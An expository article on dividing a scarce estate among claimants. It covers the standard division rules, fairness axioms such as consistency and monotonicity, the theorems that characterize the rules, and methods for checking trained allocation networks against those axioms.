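# Checking learned allocation policies against fairness axioms

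## Division rules, fairness axioms and learned policies

A claims problem arises when there is too little of a resource to meet everyone's claims on it, as when a firm goes bankrupt or a benefactor leaves his heirs less than he promised. The problem consists of a set of claimants, a claim for each, and an estate no larger than the sum of the claims. A division rule is a function that, for every claims problem, gives each claimant an award between zero and their claim, with the awards summing to the estate. According to Thomson's *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (2014), the formal study of such rules began in earnest with O'Neill's work in 1982. Economists compare the rules by axioms, which are properties that a rule must have on every problem to which they apply, for example that people with equal claims get equal awards.

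A learned allocation policy is a trained model used as a division rule. It takes in numbers describing the people and the resource and outputs an amount for each person. Nobody wrote down the rule it follows, so someone has to check whether it satisfies an axiom instead of looking up the answer. The method depends on the axiom, the model and how much of the model the checker can see.

### One estate, five rules

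In this example, three claimants have claims of 100, 200 and 300 on an estate of 200. We write cᵢ for a claim, E for the estate and C for the sum of the claims, which is 600 here. Five standard rules each divide this estate differently.

| Rule | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
| Constrained equal awards (CEA) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
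| Constrained equal losses (CEL) | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| Talmud | 50 | 75 | 75 |
| Random arrival | 33.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |

The proportional rule awards cᵢE/C, so each claimant here gets a third of their claim. CEA awards min(cᵢ, α), with α chosen to make the awards sum to the estate. Everyone gets the same amount unless it would exceed their claim. Here each claimant gets 66.7, which is less than the smallest claim. CEL equalises losses instead, awarding max(0, cᵢ − β). The claimants must lose 400 in total, but an equal loss of 133.3 would exceed the smallest claim, so that claimant gets nothing and the other two lose 150 each.

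If the estate is at most C/2, the Talmud rule applies CEA to the half-claims, here 50, 100 and 150, so the smallest claimant gets 50 and the other two get 75 each. If the estate is larger, the rule gives everyone half their claim and divides the rest by applying CEL to the half-claims. Under the random arrival rule, claimants arrive one at a time, each taking their full claim or whatever is left, and the results are averaged over all possible orders. Over the six possible orders here, the smallest claimant collects 200 in total and the others 500 each, and dividing by six gives the last row of the table.

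Aumann (2002), in *Game Theory in the Talmud*, discusses a passage on three creditors with exactly these claims. It prescribes 33⅓ each for an estate of 100, (50, 75, 75) for 200, and (50, 100, 150) for 300. The first division looks equal and the last looks proportional, but the middle one went unexplained for about two thousand years. Some authorities preferred to split the 200 equally, and another Talmudic source divides it into 33⅓, 83⅓ and 83⅓, which are the awards under the random arrival rule.

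In Aumann's account, the key is a rule for two claimants from another tractate, where one person claims a whole garment and another claims half. Each concedes the part he does not claim, and they split the contested remainder equally, so the first gets three quarters and the second gets one quarter. The literature calls this the contested garment rule, or concede-and-divide. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) gives the award of claimant i against claimant j as (E + min(cᵢ, E) − min(cⱼ, E))/2, where E is the amount to be divided and cᵢ is the claim of i. In the division (50, 75, 75), every pair splits its joint amount in this way. For example, the claimants with the two smallest claims hold 125 together. The one who claims 100 concedes 25 to the other, and they split the remaining 100 equally, which gives 50 and 75.

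### The axioms

*Equal treatment of equals* requires equal awards for equal claims. All five rules satisfy it. If two people each claim 100 from an estate of 100, each gets 50. A priority rule, which pays people in full in a fixed order until the money runs out, gives (100, 0) and fails. Such rules are common in practice. Stovall (2013), in *Asymmetric Parametric Division Rules*, cites ordinary queues and American bankruptcy law, under which a failed firm pays its federal taxes before its other debts.

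*Anonymity* is stronger than the requirement that equal claims get equal awards. It requires that relabelling the claimants relabels the awards in the same way and changes nothing else. When the claims in the running example are listed as (300, 200, 100), the proportional rule returns (100, 66.7, 33.3), as anonymity requires. An artificial rule that applies CEA when the first-listed claimant has the largest claim, and the proportional rule otherwise, always gives equal awards to equal claims but violates anonymity. With an estate of 120, it awards (40, 80) for claims of (100, 200) but (60, 60) for claims of (200, 100), where anonymity requires (80, 40). A network with a separate input for each position in the list can easily fail in this way, because nothing in its structure makes the positions interchangeable. The term "symmetry" can refer to either property.

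*Resource monotonicity* holds if no award falls when the estate grows. When the estate in the example rises from 200 to 300, the Talmud awards go from (50, 75, 75) to (50, 100, 150), so the rule passes this check. A rule that uses CEA for estates up to 200 and CEL above that fails, because the smallest claimant gets 66.7 from an estate of 200 and nothing from an estate of 210.

*Claims monotonicity* requires that a claimant's award not fall when their own claim grows. If the smallest claim rises from 100 to 150, the Talmud rule raises that claimant's award from 50 to 66.7. A rule that pays the smallest claim first violates the axiom. It gives (100, 100, 0) in the running example, but if the first claimant asks for 250 instead of 100, the claim of 200 is paid first and the first claimant gets nothing. Where larger claims can earn larger awards, however, people have a reason to exaggerate,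 a problem that Zumer and colleagues take as their starting point. A policy that works from self-reported claims has the same weakness, however well it scores on the axiom.

A rule is *consistent* if, when some claimants leave with their awards and the rule divides what is left among the others, those who stay get the same awards as before. *Bilateral consistency* requires this only when exactly two claimants remain. Suppose 200 is divided among claims of 100, 200 and 300. Under the Talmud rule, the smallest claimant leaves with 50, and the rule divides the remaining 150 between the other two as 75 and 75, the same as before. Random arrival is not consistent, but a check that removed only the smallest claimant would miss this. If that claimant leaves with 33.3, the other two still get 83.3 each. If the largest claimant leaves with 83.3 instead, the rule divides the remaining 116.7 between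 the claims of 100 and 200 as 50 and 66.7, where they previously got 33.3 and 83.3. *Null claims consistency* is a much weaker property that applies only when the claimants who leave have claims of zero.

The two composition axioms apply when the estate turns out to differ from the first estimate. Under *composition down*, the estate shrinks after a first division, and treating the first awards as claims on the smaller estate must give the same result as dividing the smaller estate directly. CEA passes when an estate of 200 falls to 150, because dividing 150 directly and using the first awards of 66.7 as claims both give 50 each. The Talmud rule fails when the estate falls from 200 to 100. Dividing 100 directly gives 33.3 each, while using the first awards of (50, 75, 75) as claims gives (25, 37.5, 37.5).

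*Composition up* applies when an estate grows after it has been divided. Claimants keep their first awards, their claims fall by those amounts, and the rule divides the extra money using the reduced claims. The axiom requires the total awards to match those from dividing the whole estate at once. With claims of (100, 200, 300) and an estate of 200, the proportional rule awards (33.3, 66.7, 100) whether it divides the money at once or in two steps of 100. The Talmud rule violates the axiom because it awards (50, 75, 75) in one step but 66.7 each in two.

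A few other properties recur in the theorems on division rules, some of which show that only one rule satisfies a short list of axioms. Order preservation requires larger claims to get awards at least as large and to bear losses at least as large. Paying the smallest claim first violates it, since the claim of 300 gets nothing. Homogeneity requires that multiplying the claims and the estate by the same number multiplies the awards by that number. A rule that gives everyone the first 10 and divides the rest in proportion to the remaining claims violates it. Thomson warns against reading homogeneity as just a change of currency, since it requires a rule to treat small and large stakes the same way.

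Self-duality requires a rule to divide what is available in the same way as it divides what is missing. With claims of 100, 200 and 300, an estate of 200 leaves a shortfall of 400, so each claimant's awards from estates of 200 and 400 must add up to their claim. The Talmud rule meets this requirement, with awards of (50, 75, 75) and (50, 125, 225). Constrained equal awards (CEA) violates it by giving 66.7 each and then (100, 150, 150). Claims truncation invariance requires a rule to ignore the part of any claim that exceeds the whole estate. When the estate is 200, cutting the claim of 300 to 200 does not affect the Talmud awards but changes the proportional awards to (40, 80, 80). Continuity requires small changes in a problem to cause only small changes in awards. No finite set of evaluations can refute it, because a continuous function can pass through any finite set of points.

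### The same awards from cooperative games

The Talmud and random arrival rules can also be derived from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group might share what its members can secure together. O'Neill turned a claims problem into such a game by defining each coalition's worth as what is left of the estate after everyone outside the coalition is paid in full, or zero if nothing is left: v(S) = max(0, E − the sum of the claims outside S). In the running example, the coalition of the two claimants with the largest claims has worth 200 − 100 = 100, the coalition of all three has worth 200, and every other coalition has worth zero.

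The Shapley value of a game gives each player the average worth he or she adds on joining, taken over all orders in which the players can join one by one. The smallest claimant adds 100 when joining last, which happens in two of the six orders, and otherwise adds nothing, so the average is 200/6, or 33.3. The claimant with 200 adds 200 in the two orders where he joins last and 100 in the one where he joins after the largest claimant and before the smallest, for an average of 500/6, or 83.3. These equal the random arrival awards. The two methods always agree because reversing an order makes the player who joins last the first to reach the money.

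Another solution, the nucleolus, is based on the excess of each coalition. *Neural Payoff Machines* (Cornelisse, Rood and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the coalition's worth minus the total its members receive, which is what they could gain by breaking away. The nucleolus makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. If the smallest claimant receives x, that claimant's excess is −x, and the other two together have an excess of 100 − (200 − x), or x − 100. The larger of these is lowest at x = 50. The remaining 150 is split evenly, because any other split would raise the excess of whichever claimant got less. The result is (50, 75, 75), and Aumann and Maschler proved in 1985 that the nucleolus of the bankruptcy game always gives the Talmud awards.

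Yamazaki and Matsui (2025), in *On Computing the Shapley Value in Bankruptcy Games*, report that the nucleolus of a bankruptcy game can be computed in polynomial time, whereas computing the exact Shapley value is #P-complete, meaning that no fast general method is known. They therefore offer a sampling scheme that approximates the Shapley value. The exact Shapley value always satisfies equal treatment of equals, but a sampled approximation can violate it, because averaging over only some of the orders of claimants can by chance give two equal claimants different awards.

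### How a policy learns to allocate

Solutions like the Shapley value take a lot of computation, which is one reason to train a network. Cornelisse and colleagues worked with weighted voting games, in which a coalition wins if its members' weights reach a quota. They generated thousands of games, computed the Shapley value and other solutions for each, and adjusted the network's numerical parameters to reduce the squared difference between its payoffs and the computed ones. This training by imitation rewards closeness to a target on average, which does not guarantee that the network has the target's properties. *Learning How to Vote with Principles* (2024) reports that networks trained on data from established voting rules "struggle to vote with principles".

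Training by reward does not require a target allocation. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) had four people draw on a common pool that started at 200 units. In each round the policy awarded each player an amount, and the player kept some of it and returned the rest to the pool, where it grew by 40 per cent. The researchers trained the policy to maximise the total that players kept over the whole game, using simulated players first trained to behave like human ones. Their objective did not include fairness, but a reward can include it. *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand* (2026) describes an allocation network whose reward is a weighted combination of fairness losses. A penalty in the reward discourages violations during training but does not rule them out, whereas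 a network whose structure enforces the axiom does.

A trained network is a formula in the narrow sense that its output is a fixed calculation from its inputs and weights, but it has so many weights that reading the calculation tells a person almost nothing about how one claimant's award changes when the estate does. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Deep mechanism design*, treat this as the usual drawback of more expressive models. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) write in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, the preprint of the common-pool study, that the policy "remains hard to understand or explain". They probed it by feeding it false information about the size of the pool and found that it divided more equally as the pool grew. Then they built a simple rule to approximate it.

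That simple rule can be checked against an axiom by hand because its formula is readable. With R in the pool, each of the four players gets w·R/4 plus (1 − w)·R times the player's share of the last round's returns, where w = (R/200)²². The division is close to proportional until the pool is nearly full, then shifts rapidly to equal shares. A player who made half of the last round's returns gets 85.6 from a pool of 180, where w is about 0.1, but only 50 from a pool of 200, where w is 1. The award drops by more than a third although the pool is larger, so the rule fails resource monotonicity if the pool counts as the estate and the last round's returns as the claims.

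The drop follows from the rule's design, which uses abundance to bring poorer players back into the game, and the people who played under this rule preferred it to the trained policy. It is debatable whether the axiom is right for such a setting. Two lines of arithmetic were enough to show that the rule violates it, but checking the trained network requires running it at both pool sizes. In one of the experiments, the network and the simple rule produced statistically indistinguishable total gains, but they could still treat this player differently.

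### What a check needs

Each axiom becomes a test by picking a problem, running the policy, and comparing outputs.

| Property | Evaluations one check compares | What differs between them | Changing number of claimants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards within claims and summing to the estate | 1 | – | No |
| Equal treatment of equals | 1 | – (two outputs compared) | No |
| Order preservation | 1 | – (two outputs compared) | No |
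| Anonymity | 2 | Order of the claimants | No |
| Resource monotonicity | 2 | Estate | No |
| Claims monotonicity | 2 | One claim | No |
| Homogeneity | 2 | Scale of claims and estate | No |
| Self-duality | 2 | Estate E against C − E | No |
| Claims truncation invariance | 2 | Claims above the estate | No |
| Composition down | 3 | Estate; then awards replace claims | No |
| Composition up | 3 | Estate; then claims shrink by awards | No |
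| Consistency, for one departing group | 2 | Claimants and estate | Yes |

Checking bilateral consistency for every pair on a single problem takes one evaluation of the full problem and one more for each pair, which makes four evaluations with three claimants and 46 with ten. In the consistency and composition checks, part of one evaluation's output becomes the input of another, so the full list of test problems isn't known in advance. Composition down can also turn an award of zero, such as the smallest claimant's under CEL, into a claim of zero, so the policy has to accept zero claims as input.

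A network built for exactly three claimants has no output for a problem with two, so consistency is neither true nor false of it and cannot be tested. Cornelisse and colleagues tried two ways of covering different group sizes. They trained a separate network for each number of players from four to twenty, in which case consistency applies to the whole family of networks. They also trained a single network with twenty input slots and filled the unused ones with zeros. It could handle different group sizes but was less accurate. Padding of this kind also blurs the difference between an absent claimant and one who claims nothing, which makes null claims consistency nearly trivial but leaves consistency proper as a real test.

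Real policies often violate the definition of a division rule slightly, which makes the estate that remains after a departure ambiguous. Thomson describes this estate both as the original estate minus what the leavers took and as the sum of what the stayers had. These amounts are equal for a division rule. If a network's awards sum to 198 when the estate is 200, they differ by 2, and whoever runs the check has to choose one and report the choice.

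Many policies also take in more than claims and an estate. The network in *Trading Utility for Dynamic Fairness in Multiple Resource Division with Sequential Demand* receives the current demands, the leftover resources, the previous allocation and the point reached in the sequence. The common-pool policy of Koster and colleagues has a memory of the game so far. A test of resource monotonicity must hold these other inputs fixed, or their effects will be mixed with the effect of the estate. Extra inputs also make it less clear who counts as equal. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, trained an allocator for people linked in a network and distilled it into simpler rules, one of which depends on how many links people have. Two people with the same contributions can then get different amounts because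 of their positions in the network. This violates equal treatment if the claim is the contribution alone, but may not if the claim includes position.

What a checker can prove also depends on their access to the model. With query access, they can only submit problems and read the awards. One bad comparison proves a violation, but no number of clean tests can rule one out, because untested problems remain between the tested ones. With access to the weights, the checker can reason about all inputs at once and may be able to prove that no violation exists, though the proof can be infeasible in practice. For ReLU networks, a common type built from piecewise linear units, deciding from the weights whether the output ever falls as one chosen input rises is co-NP-complete, according to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026). A violation is easy to confirm once found,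 but no known method can quickly certify the absence of violations for every network.

The violation rate is how often an axiom fails on a stated distribution of problems, and the violation size is how much of the resource a failure affects. Random arrival's failure of consistency above has a size of 16.7, which is 8 per cent of the original estate and 14 per cent of the reduced one, so a size given as a percentage needs a stated base. The rate depends on the distribution. For example, if a tester draws claims at random from a continuous range, two claims are equal with probability zero, so a policy that treats equal claims very differently will show no failures unless the tester creates ties on purpose.

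A policy's imitation error limits the size of its violations. Suppose every award a policy gives lies within ε of the award under a rule that is resource monotonic and consistent. When the estate grows, an award under the policy can fall by at most 2ε, one ε for each evaluation. In a bilateral consistency check the limit is 4ε, because the two remaining awards may also add up to an estate that is off by 2ε. Imitation error does not limit the violation rate in the same way. If the tester raises the estate in steps much smaller than ε, tiny errors can make awards fall on a large share of the steps, so a policy that is accurate to the penny can have a higher violation rate than one that rarely fails but sometimes takes half of a claimant's award. The limits on size also require ε to cover the largest error over all problems. The mean absolute error that Cornelisse and colleagues report for their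 networks does not provide this, because an average can be small even when a few claimants' awards are far off.

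## What the theorems prove about division rules

A characterization is a theorem that exactly one division rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a given list of axioms. One part of the proof shows that the named rule satisfies every axiom, which is often quick. The other part takes an arbitrary rule that satisfies the axioms and applies them in turn until only one set of awards is possible.

Economists mostly use these theorems to argue for a rule, but an auditor can use them to test a learned policy. A policy that satisfies every axiom on the list must give the same awards as the named rule, so any difference in awards shows that the policy violates at least one axiom. The rule's awards are usually easy to compute.

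### From two claimants to many

The contested garment rule, which splits the disputed part of an amount equally, covers only two claimants. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud*, proved that the Talmud rule is the only extension to larger groups in which every pair of claimants divides its joint amount by the contested garment rule.

At most one division of an estate can pass the test for every pair. Suppose two different divisions, A and B, both passed. Their totals are equal, so some claimant, Ann, gets more under A, and another, Bob, gets more under B. The contested garment rule never gives either of two people less when their joint amount grows, so whichever division gives Ann and Bob at least as much in total must also give each of them at least as much. Neither A nor B does this, so they cannot both pass.

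In the running example, with claims of 100, 200 and 300 on an estate of 200, the Talmud awards of (50, 75, 75) pass the test for every pair. The random arrival rule agrees with the contested garment rule when there are two claimants, but here it awards (33.3, 83.3, 83.3). Those are not the Talmud awards, so at least one pair must fail the test. Dietzenbacher, Tamura and Thomson (2023) work through the pair with claims of 100 and 300 in *Partial-implementation invariance and claims problems*. Dividing that pair's combined 116.7 again by the contested garment rule gives 50 and 66.7 instead of 33.3 and 83.3. The pair with claims of 100 and 200 fails in the same way.

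Random arrival is the Shapley value of the bankruptcy game, so even a network that copied the Shapley value perfectly would fail a consistency audit here by 16.7. A network that came within 8 units of the Shapley value on every award would also fail, because two errors of 8 add up to at most 16. Errors in the pair's joint amount make no difference, since the smaller claimant's target stays at 50 for any joint amount between 100 and 300. *Allocation Under Unknown Overlaps* (Abraham and Avraham-Re'em, 2026) uses the uniqueness theorem to show, without checking any pairs, that five extensions of the contested garment rule are inconsistent. The five include random arrival and a rule the paper itself proposes.

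Axioms can also replace the contested garment rule in the theorem. Dietzenbacher and colleagues, following an argument by Dagan, show that for two claimants the contested garment rule is the only rule that satisfies equal treatment of equals, claims truncation invariance and *minimal rights first*. A claimant's minimal right is what would be left after paying everyone else in full, or zero if nothing would be left. The axiom requires that handing out the minimal rights, subtracting them from the claims and then dividing the rest gives the same awards as dividing everything at once.

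If two claimants claim 100 and 200 from an estate of 80, truncation cuts both claims to 80, and the claimants, now equal, get 40 each. With an estate of 150, the larger claimant first receives a minimal right of 50. That leaves 100 to divide between claims of 100 and 150. Truncation cuts the larger claim to 100, so each claimant gets another 50, and the final awards are 50 and 100. With an estate of 250, the minimal rights are 50 and 150, and both remaining claims are 50. The claimants split the last 50 equally, for totals of 75 and 175. The three axioms settle every two-claimant problem in one of these ways. If consistency is added, the Talmud rule is the only rule that satisfies the axioms for groups of any size.

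Other lists of axioms lead to the same rule. Zumer and colleagues cite a result that it is the only rule that satisfies bilateral consistency, self-duality and *securement*, which guarantees each of n claimants at least 1/n of the smaller of their claim and the estate. An auditor who uses this list does not need test problems with tied claims.

Consistency compares problems with different numbers of claimants, but a network with exactly three inputs cannot vary that number. Dietzenbacher and colleagues avoid this difficulty with an axiom called *partial-implementation invariance*. Claimants who have collected their awards stay on the list with claims of zero, and the others must get the same as before. An auditor can therefore test a three-input network for this property by setting the claims of paid claimants to zero. For a fixed group, the Talmud rule is the only one that satisfies this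 axiom together with equal treatment of equals, claims truncation invariance and minimal rights first. But the axiom does not link groups of different sizes. A rule that divides proportionally among up to three claimants and uses constrained equal awards (CEA) for four or more satisfies it but is not consistent.

### Rules with one common parameter

Young proved in 1987 that the *parametric rules* are the only rules that satisfy equal treatment of equals, continuity and consistency. Thomson calls this theorem the central result on consistency. A parametric rule uses a function f(c, λ) that gives the award for a claim of c at parameter value λ. The function is continuous, never falls as λ rises, and runs from 0 at the lowest value of λ to c at the highest. The rule applies the same λ to every claimant, chosen so that the awards sum to the estate.

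| Rule | f(c, λ) | Range of λ | λ in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | λc | 0 to 1 | 1/3 |
| CEA | min(c, λ) | 0 to ∞ | 66.7 |
| Constrained equal losses (CEL) | max(0, c − 1/λ) | 0 to ∞ | 1/150 |
| Talmud | min(c/2, −1/λ) below zero, c/2 at zero, max(c/2, c − 1/λ) above zero | −∞ to ∞ | −1/75 |

*How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors* describes a physical version of the Talmud rule by the political scientist Marek Kaminski, who showed how to build glassware for any given debts so that a quantity of liquid equal to the estate settles into the shares the rule prescribes. One can picture a parametric rule as a set of connected vessels, one for each claim, with λ as the common level of the liquid. Closing off one vessel and removing it does not change the level in the others, which is why parametric rules are consistent.

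The harder part is to show that every rule satisfying the three axioms can be described by such a function. The argument is easiest to follow when every award rises strictly with the estate, a case that Dietzenbacher and colleagues treat first. They use a claimant with a claim of 1 as a gauge, and define f(c, λ) as the award for a claim of c when its holder shares an estate with only the gauge claimant, who gets λ. They then take any two people from a larger problem and add the gauge claimant, with just enough extra money for the pair to keep the same joint amount. By consistency, neither person's award changes. Consistency also applies to each of them alone with the gauge claimant, so both awards are given by f at the same λ. By equal treatment of equals, it does not matter who holds which claim. Rules like CEA need more work, because the gauge claimant's award stops rising once it reaches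 1.

The theorem implies that any rule satisfying the three axioms is also resource monotonic, because f never falls as λ rises, so this property needs no separate test. If a policy lowers someone's award when the estate grows, it must violate at least one of the axioms, even if direct tests of all three found no violation. The axioms do not imply claims monotonicity. For example, the function f(c, λ) = cλᶜ, with λ between 0 and 1, defines a parametric rule under which two people with claims of 1 each get 0.14 from an estate of 0.28. If one of them raises the claim to 2, λ becomes 0.2 and that person's award drops to 0.08.

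Without equal treatment of equals, each person can have a separate function. Stovall characterized these asymmetric parametric rules, which include paying people in a fixed order. The theorem assumes resource monotonicity and two technical axioms as well as continuity and consistency.

### Dividing in steps

Composition down narrows the parametric family further. In 1988 Young applied it to taxation, where the claims are people's incomes before tax and the estate is the total income left after tax. He studied *equal-sacrifice rules*, which follow a principle of John Stuart Mill's. Each rule has a utility function U and sets the awards xᵢ so that U(cᵢ) − U(xᵢ) is the same for everyone. If U is the logarithm, this gives the proportional rule, under which everyone keeps the same fraction of their income.

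Stovall (2019), in *Equal sacrifice taxation*, lists Young's axioms as continuity, consistency, composition down, equal treatment of equals, strict resource monotonicity and strict order preservation of awards. The two strict axioms require every award to rise with the estate and larger claims to get larger awards. They exclude CEA, which can give unequal claims the same award, and CEL, which can give a positive claim nothing. Stovall also proves that strict resource monotonicity follows from the other five axioms, so an auditor who checks those five doesn't need to test it.

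Equal-sacrifice rules satisfy composition down because sacrifices add up. If everyone gives up 3 units of utility in one round of taxation and 2 in the next, everyone has given up 5, as they would have in a single round that raised the same total. These rules can violate composition up. With U(x) = −1/x, dividing 200 at once in the running example gives (51.6, 69.6, 78.8). Dividing 100 first, and then another 100 using the reduced claims, gives totals of (56.5, 69.2, 74.3).

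Moulin (2000) characterized the rules that satisfy consistency, homogeneity and both composition axioms. Schlegel (2026) restates the result in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*. Under these axioms, claimants fall into priority classes, and the rule pays each class in full before the next gets anything. Within a class of three or more claimants, the rule is proportional, weighted CEA or weighted CEL. Adding equal treatment of equals rules out priority classes and weights, leaving only the proportional, CEA and CEL rules.

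A shorter proof by Thomson uses *award paths*, the curves that awards trace as the estate grows from zero to the sum of the claims. Consistency requires the path for three claimants, when projected onto any two of them, to follow the path for those two. Under homogeneity, two-claimant paths consist of straight segments, and any kink in one path must be compatible with the paths for the other pairs. The proof counts kinks to determine which paths can occur together.

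Moulin left open what happens without homogeneity. Chambers conjectured in 2006 that, with symmetry, the same three rules would remain. Schlegel answers Moulin's question and refutes the conjecture with a continuous family of rules. Each member has a number θ, a function φ(x) = (e^(θx) − 1)/θ, and awards that satisfy

φ(xᵢ) = λφ(cᵢ),

where λ lies between 0 and 1, is the same for everyone, and makes the awards sum to the estate. At θ = 0, φ(x) is just x and the rule is proportional. As θ falls towards −∞ the awards approach those of CEA, and as it rises towards +∞ they approach those of CEL. With these two limits included, the family contains every rule that satisfies equal treatment of equals, bilateral consistency, composition down and composition up, and no others.

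For the member with θ = 0.01, φ turns the running example's claims of 100, 200 and 300 into 171.8, 638.9 and 1,908.6. Multiplying these by λ = 0.1249 gives 21.5, 79.8 and 238.4, and applying the inverse of φ gives awards of 19.4, 58.7 and 121.9, which sum to 200.

| θ | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ (CEA) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| −0.01 | 46.6 | 71.3 | 82.1 |
| 0 (proportional) | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100 |
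| 0.01 | 19.4 | 58.7 | 121.9 |
| +∞ (CEL) | 0 | 50 | 150 |

A higher θ always makes the awards more unequal, so in taxation a lower θ means a more progressive system. Schlegel's work on the problem began with futures exchanges, which sometimes have to cut back profitable positions because a losing trader cannot pay.

The proportions in which these rules divide an estate depend on the size of the problem. With θ still at 0.01, claims of 1, 2 and 3 on an estate of 2 produce awards within 0.003 of the proportional ones, but multiplying the claims and the estate by 1,000 produces awards within 1 of the CEL awards (0, 500, 1,500). A tester who tried only small problems would conclude that the policy was proportional.

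The formula makes both composition axioms easy to verify. Dividing twice on the way down multiplies one λ by another, so the result has the same form as a single division. On the way up the same argument works for losses, because they follow the formula with −θ in place of θ. To show that there are no other such rules, Schlegel starts from Young's theorem, which gives a utility function U for awards. Applied to losses, the theorem gives another utility function, V. Since both describe the same rule, they must satisfy

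U′(c)/U′(x) + V′(c)/V′(c − x) = 1

for every claim c and every award x between 0 and c. For the proportional rule both functions are logarithms, and the two terms are x/c and (c − x)/c. The only solutions are the logarithms of the functions φ. If a rule ever pays one claim in full, or gives it nothing, while the estate is neither empty nor enough for everyone, a separate argument forces it to be CEA or CEL. AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the proof ideas, and Schlegel posed the question, verified the results and simplified the proofs.

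Continuity is not on Schlegel's list because it follows from consistency and the two composition axioms. Together, these axioms imply that between any two problems with the same claimants, no award can change by more than the sum of the changes in the claims and the estate. A tester can check this bound. If raising one claim by 1 changes anyone's award by more than 1, the policy violates at least one of the three axioms.

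### Mixtures that lose consistency

Averaging the proportional rule and CEA is an obvious compromise, but the average is not consistent, even though both rules are. In the running example, the average gives (50, 66.7, 83.3). If the largest claimant leaves with 83.3, the proportional rule divides the remaining 116.7 into 38.9 and 77.8, and CEA gives 58.3 to each, so the average becomes (48.6, 68.1) instead of (50, 66.7). The failure is easy to miss because each award changes by only 1.4, and if the middle claimant leaves instead, the remaining awards don't change.

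Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems*, cite Thomson's general result that no weighted average of these two rules, other than the rules themselves, is consistent for larger groups, even if the weights vary with the claims. Averaging CEA and CEL also breaks consistency. Dietzenbacher and colleagues give an example with the same three claims and an estate of 240, in which the smallest claimant's award falls from 40 to 32.5 when the largest claimant collects first and the rule is applied again to the other two.

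Averaging preserves equal treatment of equals, resource monotonicity and claims monotonicity, because those axioms compare awards on problems fixed in advance. It can break consistency, because in a consistency check the first awards determine the next problem. A network that minimises squared error on examples drawn half from the proportional rule and half from CEA learns to output their average, which is inconsistent even though every example came from a consistent rule.

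Bandyopadhyay and colleagues combine the two rules while keeping consistency. Everyone first gets a fixed amount L, or their whole claim if that is smaller, and the rule divides the rest in proportion to what people are still owed. If the estate cannot cover L for everyone, the rule uses CEA. With L = 25 in the running example, everyone gets 25 and then 23.8 per cent of their remaining claim, for awards of (42.9, 66.7, 90.5). When one claimant leaves, the others still get 25 plus 23.8 per cent of their remaining claim, so their awards stay the same. Like any rule with a fixed first payment, this one is not homogeneous. A related rule sets L equal to the smallest claim, which avoids choosing a fixed sum, but it is not consistent.

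### When a fair rule can be inconsistent

Whether an inconsistent policy is defective depends partly on the kind of claims it handles. Abraham and Avraham-Re'em distinguish debts from claims of ownership. Debts can all be valid at once, even when there is too little money to pay them. Claims of ownership contradict each other where they concern the same part of an object, so it matters how they overlap. Suppose one person claims a whole garment and two others claim half of it each. If everyone knew the overlaps, the natural division would split each part equally among its claimants. The shares would be (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) if the two half-claims concern the same half, and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) if they concern different halves.

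Often nobody knows how the claims overlap. The rule that Abraham and Avraham-Re'em propose assumes that the claims are unrelated, as far as their sizes allow. For the garment, each half-claim then covers half of the other. This divides the garment into four quarters, claimed by the first person alone, by the first and second, by the first and third, and by all three. Splitting each quarter equally among its claimants gives (7/12, 5/24, 5/24).

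This rule fails bilateral consistency. If the third person leaves with 5/24, the rule divides the remaining 19/24 between the other two as the contested garment rule would, and the second person gets 1/4 instead of 5/24. The reduced problem accounts for the amount the third person took, but not for his dispute over part of what the second person claimed.

In place of consistency, the same paper proposes *resource consistency*, which divides the object into pieces instead of dividing the group. A rule must give each person the same total whether it divides the object whole or piece by piece. If the garment is cut along the third person's claim, the claims on the half he claims are (1, 1/2, 1) and the awards are (5/12, 1/6, 5/12), as fractions of that half. On the other half he claims nothing, and the awards are (3/4, 1/4, 0). Averaging the two halves gives (7/12, 5/24, 5/24), the same as for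 the whole garment. When nobody claims the whole object, the claims on each piece have to be rescaled before the rule divides it. Abraham and Avraham-Re'em prove that theirs is the only resource-consistent rule that gives away the whole object, treats equal claims equally and awards nothing for a claim of zero. The Talmud rule is not resource-consistent. It gives (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for the garment as a whole, but its awards on the two halves average to (9/16, 1/4, 3/16).

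The estate of 200 in the running example can be read as a bankrupt firm's money or as disputed property. If it is disputed property, the people with claims of 200 and 300 claim all of it, and the person with a claim of 100 claims half. All three share that half, for 33.3 each, and the two larger claimants share the other half, for another 50 each. The resulting awards, (33.3, 83.3, 83.3), are the same random arrival awards that failed the consistency check. The two rules differ on other problems, including the garment. A network that outputs these awards is right if it is dividing disputed property, but has a violation of 16.7 if it is dividing a bankrupt firm's money among creditors.

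Even for debts, the case for consistency depends on how people will use the policy. Thomson notes that economists often describe consistency as an operational principle, although one can also read it as a fairness requirement. The operational argument is strong when claimants collect at different times and someone may rerun the policy on those who remain, but weak when the policy runs once and pays everyone on the same day.

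### What an auditor gains

When a theorem shows that only one rule satisfies a list of axioms, an auditor can compare the policy with that rule on any problem. One clear difference proves that the policy violates some axiom on the list, though not which one or where. The list can be very short. For example, Thomson reports that the proportional rule is the only one under which, for fixed claims, the awards from two estates always add up to the awards from the combined estate. Such awards must rise in a straight line from zero to the full claims as the estate grows, which is proportional division. The Talmud rule fails because it awards the smallest claimant 33.3 from an estate of 100 but only 50 from an estate of 200.

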